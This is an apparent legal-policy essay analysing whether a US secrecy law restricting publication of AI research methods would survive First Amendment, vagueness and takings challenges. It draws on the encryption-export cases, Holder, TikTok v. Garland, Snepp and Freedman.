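Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their treaty by arguing that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a reasonable defence of a treaty that stops everyone, but not of a secrecy law, which could let a few approved companies continue while preventing everyone else from learning what they find.

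Princeton CITP doubts that limiting information is the right tool even for nuclear secrets, if ordinary people can use a model that reconstructs them. It suggests focusing on the later steps towards harm. For AI research, those steps include buying chips, running large training jobs and releasing models, which are all easier to observe than an idea. But controls on chips and training weaken as algorithms improve, so they do not remove the problem that led MIRI to propose restricting research.

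## Would a born-secret law for AI research be constitutional?

Even if Congress could write a workable secrecy law for AI research, the courts might strike it down. The closest precedents come from 1990s disputes over encryption software, which, like a method of training AI, people can both read and run on a computer.

### Is an algorithm speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995 over its export rules for cryptography, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. He had invented an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a paper, in a program that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in a set of English instructions. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for all three, but dropped its claim over the paper after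 he sued.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest rules that covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into an output of fixed length. He wanted to show that anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function. His program left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself, which made it easier to see as an argument rather than a product.

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* quotes her finding that the rules restrained scholars in "teaching a class, publishing their ideas, speaking at conferences" and writing to colleagues online. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, explained that programmers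 write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it. Cryptographers express ideas in code much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. Fletcher answered that if "one drop" of function were enough to remove constitutional protection, spoken words would lose it as soon as computers could obey them.

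The government's best reply is in the dissent by Judge Nelson, who called source code a tool for building an encryption machine and thought that most people who obtain it want to hide their messages, not read the code. The U.S. Department of Commerce similarly wrote, in a letter about a diskette of encryption software, that it controlled the diskette because the software could encrypt messages, not because of its "informational value".

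This reply is more convincing for finished programs than for papers. The encryption rules exempted printed source code, although the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan. A secrecy law for AI methods would go further, because it would mainly restrict explanations of those methods.

The panel's opinion in Bernstein's case is no longer a precedent, so no court has to follow it. The Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then relaxed the rules, and the case closed in 2003 without a ruling from the larger group. Another judge may still find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive.

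*Junger v. Daley* carries more weight. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs along with his textbook on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is "inherently functional", a passage Nelson quoted in his Bernstein dissent. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2000. In a passage quoted by Mark and Scher, it held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas", but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid. Its decision still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

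The Justice Department had accepted much of this argument twenty years earlier. In May 1978, a few weeks after the secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device, its Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion for the President's science adviser. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* summarises the opinion as concluding that the licensing rules for cryptographic ideas, without meaningful safeguards, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the office wrote that prepublication review "might meet First Amendment standards" if the government had precise guidelines and proper procedures.

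The opinion stayed unpublished until a congressional hearing in February 1980, so the researchers warned about export law in 1977 could not cite it. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the House Committee on Government Operations that he strongly disagreed with it and that it did not bind his agency. He remarked that officials hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken. That could explain his own lawyers' view, but not why the Justice Department advised the government that its own rules were invalid.

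Mark and Scher conclude from the software cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach, but not model weights, which nobody reads to learn an idea. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the Bernstein panel refused to protect it, but the panel ruled only on source code. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, because a human reader can learn almost nothing from a list of a trillion numbers.

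They also suggest that research at a company might get less protection than research at a university. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) gives a reason to doubt this. The Supreme Court gives less protection to "commercial speech", but the department noted that the Court had mostly limited that category to speech that promotes a sale. An author does not lose protection just because she charges for a technical report. A company's paper on a training method would therefore probably get full protection, while a sales brochure for the same method might not.

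If an AI agent discovers the method, the government could argue that there is no human speaker to protect. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Mark and Scher also doubt that courts will give AI systems rights. But they expect the First Amendment to protect a person who uses a model to express something, and the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information, even foreign propaganda. The government's argument would therefore be strongest before anyone had read the method in the agent's logs, and weaker once a researcher understood it and decided to publish it, because the paper would be her speech.

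### How closely would judges examine the law?

American courts usually apply one of two tests to a law that restricts speech. If the law singles out a subject or a viewpoint, they apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit. Prior restraints face a separate, even harder test from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, under which the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

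The U.S. government (1996) argued in Bernstein's case that intermediate scrutiny should apply, because its export controls did not target the content of anyone's ideas. Courts have often accepted this kind of argument for software. Mark and Scher list rulings that upheld restrictions on programs for copying protected films and on files for making guns. In 2008 an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a trial court refused to dismiss the charges.

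A secrecy law for AI research would have trouble qualifying for the easier test, since it would define the forbidden papers by their subject and restrict them because readers might learn from them. The Bernstein panel did not decide which test applied to the encryption rules, but Fletcher distinguished controls on encryption products from efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas. She thought such efforts would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment."

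Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it could not use a less drastic measure, such as monitoring large training runs or controlling chips. Its best answer is that algorithmic progress makes those controls less effective every year. A judge might accept that argument for a method that cut computing needs a thousandfold, but probably not for one that saved 5 percent. The government would also have trouble if foreign researchers were free to publish the same methods, because a law that silences Americans without keeping the information from anyone is hard to call narrowly tailored.

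Judges are more willing to accept the government's predictions when national security is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups, even when that support was training in how to resolve disputes peacefully. The plaintiffs wanted to train the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. The Court accepted that the law restricted speech because of its content, but it deferred to Congress and the State Department, which had concluded that any help would free a group's other resources for violence. As Mark and Scher point out, the government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States.

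Mark and Scher use *Holder* mainly to defend licensing the release of models, arguing that a dangerous open model would save terrorists time and money. The case is less useful for suppressing research papers, because the Court stressed that the plaintiffs could still say whatever they liked about the two groups, as long as they did not work with them or under their direction. A researcher who coached a foreign army's AI laboratory would be in a similar position to the plaintiffs, unlike one who posted a paper for everyone.

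The Justice Department drew almost the same line in 1981. It relied on *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 case about an aerospace company that had helped a French firm with a manufacturing technique after the government refused it an export licence. The appeals court accepted that the government could require a licence for such help, but if the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a military one. The department concluded that the government could control speech that was part of a deal to help a foreign arms maker. It could not generally require a licence from a university lecturer, or from an engineer chatting with foreign friends at home, just because someone might later take the information abroad. In a memorandum on a later draft of the rules, the department still found "serious constitutional questions".

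The Supreme Court deferred to the government again in *TikTok v. Garland*, its unanimous decision of January 2025. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the video app or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed without deciding that the law raised a First Amendment question, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. It relied on the government's interest in keeping data about some 170 million American users away from China, and accepted Congress's prediction about what China might do with the data.

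Supporters of an AI secrecy law could cite this ruling to argue that judges need not wait for the harm to happen. But the TikTok law regulated who owned an app, and users could post the same videos elsewhere. A secrecy law would leave AI researchers with no lawful place to publish a restricted paper. The Court also described its decision as narrow.

Even a deferential judge would need evidence. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been "no demonstration of AI destruction" comparable to the proof that nuclear bombs work, and they thought a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence. The evidence could be much stronger for some discoveries than for others. If a paper explained how to break an encryption system that banks still used, criminals might be able to use the method the same day. Harm that immediate is close to Stewart's standard, which makes the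 NSA's proposed cryptography rules easier to defend than a general law. A cheaper training method, by contrast, would cause a catastrophe only if somebody used it to build a model, the model proved dangerous, and a person then misused it or lost control of it.

### Injunctions, prosecutions, licences and contracts

The government could enforce secrecy in several ways, and the choice would affect what it had to prove.

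| Tool | What the government has to show | When a judge usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Before publication |
| Criminal penalty | A valid law, and every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt | After publication |
| Licence to publish | Clear standards, short deadlines and good grounds for each refusal | Soon after a refusal |
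| Secrecy agreement | The author accepted a duty of secrecy and broke it | Usually after the breach |

Whether research classification would be a "classic prior restraint", as Mark and Scher call it, depends on how the law works. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as administrative or judicial orders that forbid speech in advance. If Congress only made it a crime to publish certain methods, and officials issued no orders, the law might avoid that label. Mark and Scher seem to recognise part of this when they note that the Pentagon Papers were already classified, and that the restraint came only when the government went to court. Such a law would still face strict scrutiny as a restriction on content.

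The Constitution also limits prosecution. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that even advocating violence is protected unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The Justice Department applied this to technical information in 1981, reasoning that speech does not lose protection just because it may enable other people to do dangerous things "at remote times and places", though it left room for an exception where very grave harm would definitely follow. Most AI research papers would fall well short of that exception.

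Prosecutors may also avoid such cases because a public trial can reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors did not charge him under the Atomic Energy Act. If the government hesitates to use its nuclear secrecy law even against accused spies, it may also hesitate to use a similar AI law against a professor.

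A licensing system could be constitutional if it had strong safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed officials to review films before release only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof there. The Bernstein panel concluded that the encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence but could refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", but could not seek court review of the final decision.

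A born-secret rule does the opposite of what *Freedman* requires, because the author must stay silent until officials release the information, and the government can win by doing nothing. To fix this, Congress could let an author publish after, say, 30 days unless the government had persuaded a judge to stop her. Such a law would meet the Justice Department's 1978 conditions fairly well if its standards were also precise.

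Good procedure might not be enough, however. The Maryland censors were looking for obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect, and the safeguards were meant to keep them from suppressing anything else. An accurate paper about machine learning does not fall into an unprotected category. The government would probably still have to prove that publishing the particular paper would cause grave harm, and a fast hearing would not make that harm easier to prove.

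Secrecy agreements avoid most of these difficulties. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to show the agency anything he wrote about its work before publishing it, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still enforced the agreement by a 6–3 vote and made him give up his earnings from the book.

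Secrecy is easiest to defend when the author agrees to it in exchange for a job and access to the government's secrets. The government then has to prove only that she broke her promise, not that her text is dangerous, and everyone else remains free to publish. Such an agreement could cover a researcher who joined a classified AI project or accepted a clearance to study weaknesses in encryption.

But *Snepp* depends on a genuine relationship of trust, and it involved an intelligence officer, not a member of the public who needed permission to practise her own trade. If the government refused to let anyone rent AI chips without signing a lifelong secrecy agreement, courts would probably treat the agreement as a licensing law. The government has limited power to make people give up constitutional rights in exchange for something it controls. An AI company's own confidentiality agreements raise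 fewer constitutional questions, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private employers. That could change if officials forced the company to impose them.

### Vagueness and fair notice

A criminal law must give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it forbids, and courts are especially strict when uncertainty might discourage speech. The defendants in the *Progressive* case argued that the Atomic Energy Act failed this test because a private citizen cannot know which facts are Restricted Data and which the government has declassified. They also said Congress had chosen "the most drastic means" available by covering all information in the field, regardless of where it came from or how many people knew it.

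Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in *The Progressive Case and the Atomic Energy Act* (1980) that the Act's information controls go too far when the government applies them to ideas that private people produce on their own. Her objection would apply even more strongly to AI, because general training methods have far more harmless uses than weapon designs do.

The government's best reply to a vagueness challenge is that it can warn people individually. When Judge Warren rejected the vagueness argument in 1979, officials had already told the editors exactly which passages they considered secret. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness claim in *Holder*, partly because the law punished only people who knew they were helping a terrorist group. A secrecy law for AI could punish only people who publish after receiving an official warning letter.

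An official letter that forbids a researcher to publish is an administrative order, and therefore a prior restraint. Congress could instead rely on a general criminal ban, which might avoid the rule against prior restraints, but researchers would have to guess which methods the ban covered. Individual orders would remove that uncertainty, but the government would have to meet the hardest test in First Amendment law.

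A court might save a vague law by reading it narrowly, as the appeals court did in *Edler*. The Justice Department warned in 1981 that the government could not count on this, because another court might find the rules so broad that they were void in every case.

### Must the government pay?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. A start-up that planned to sell a training method could therefore argue that a secrecy order had taken its property.

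The government would probably reply that it had taken nothing, because the start-up still owned the method and could use it on its own computers. Courts often accept this argument when a regulation leaves an owner with some valuable use. It would be much weaker if the start-up had no computers of its own and planned only to sell the method. Defence agencies have made a less attractive argument about inventions meant only for the military. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, they claimed that secrecy could not harm the inventor if the government chose not to buy, because he had no other market.

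The committee heard that inventors under secrecy orders had filed only 29 administrative claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders. The department had settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued, and ten had ended in denial. Congress sometimes paid cryptographers directly. In 1956 it gave William Friedman, the government's leading codebreaker, $100,000 for inventions he could not sell because they were secret. Edward Hebern, who founded the country's first cipher machine company, claimed $50 million in 1947 because the armed forces had used his ideas without paying. The government settled with his estate for $30,000 in 1958.

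A failure to provide compensation would not normally make the secrecy law invalid. The owner can sue for the money, so the Takings Clause makes secrecy more expensive without forbidding it. The clause also offers little to an academic who wanted to give her method away, because it would be difficult to put a market price on the audience, and perhaps the reputation, that she has lost.

### Banning publication, banning research or requiring reports

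A general ban on publishing new AI methods would probably fail in court. It would restrict scientific speech because of its content, cover many harmless papers, and rely on predictions about what unknown readers might do. The government would have a much better chance with an order against one paper whose danger it could demonstrate to a judge, especially if the order expired after a few months. A narrow ban on privately helping a hostile foreign laboratory would be even more likely to survive, because *Holder* and *Edler* both support it.

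A ban on doing the research might be easier to defend, even though it would restrict scientists more. Training a model on thousands of chips is conduct, like operating a reactor, and the government can regulate dangerous conduct even if it produces knowledge. Courts would probably uphold a limit on the size of training runs if Congress had good evidence of danger. The First Amendment protects academic freedom, but it has never given scientists a right to perform any experiment they like.

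The more the ban covered ideas rather than machines, the weaker the government's case would be. Some AI research consists of writing equations and short programs, which are hard to separate from speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about doctors' prescription records, the Supreme Court treated both creating and sharing information as speech. Judges would also ask why Congress had banned an experiment. If the experiment was harmless and Congress banned it only because someone might publish the result, they could see the ban as censorship imposed at the research stage.

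A duty to report findings to the government would probably survive if Congress limited it to important results and kept the reports confidential. The First Amendment also restricts laws that compel speech, but the government routinely requires companies to report facts about drugs, accidents and finances. The Atomic Energy Act's reporting duty for inventors is a precedent. To give researchers fair notice, the law could set a numerical threshold, such as a tenfold saving in a specified test.

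A duty to report would also have to leave the scientist free to publish. If she had to report a method and then wait for permission to publish it, the reporting rule would become a licensing system and need *Freedman*'s safeguards. Monsanto's case suggests that the government might have to pay a company if it promised confidentiality and then gave the company's method to a competitor. If the research itself were illegal, a scientist might refuse to report it, citing her constitutional right not to incriminate herself. Congress could solve that by promising not to use the report against her.

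The main obstacle to a reporting duty may be the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get the White House budget office's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. Mark and Scher's timetable allows 208 days for the agency to prepare its request and consult the public, and another 60 for the budget office to review it. Congress could exempt AI rules from this process without changing anyone's right to speak.
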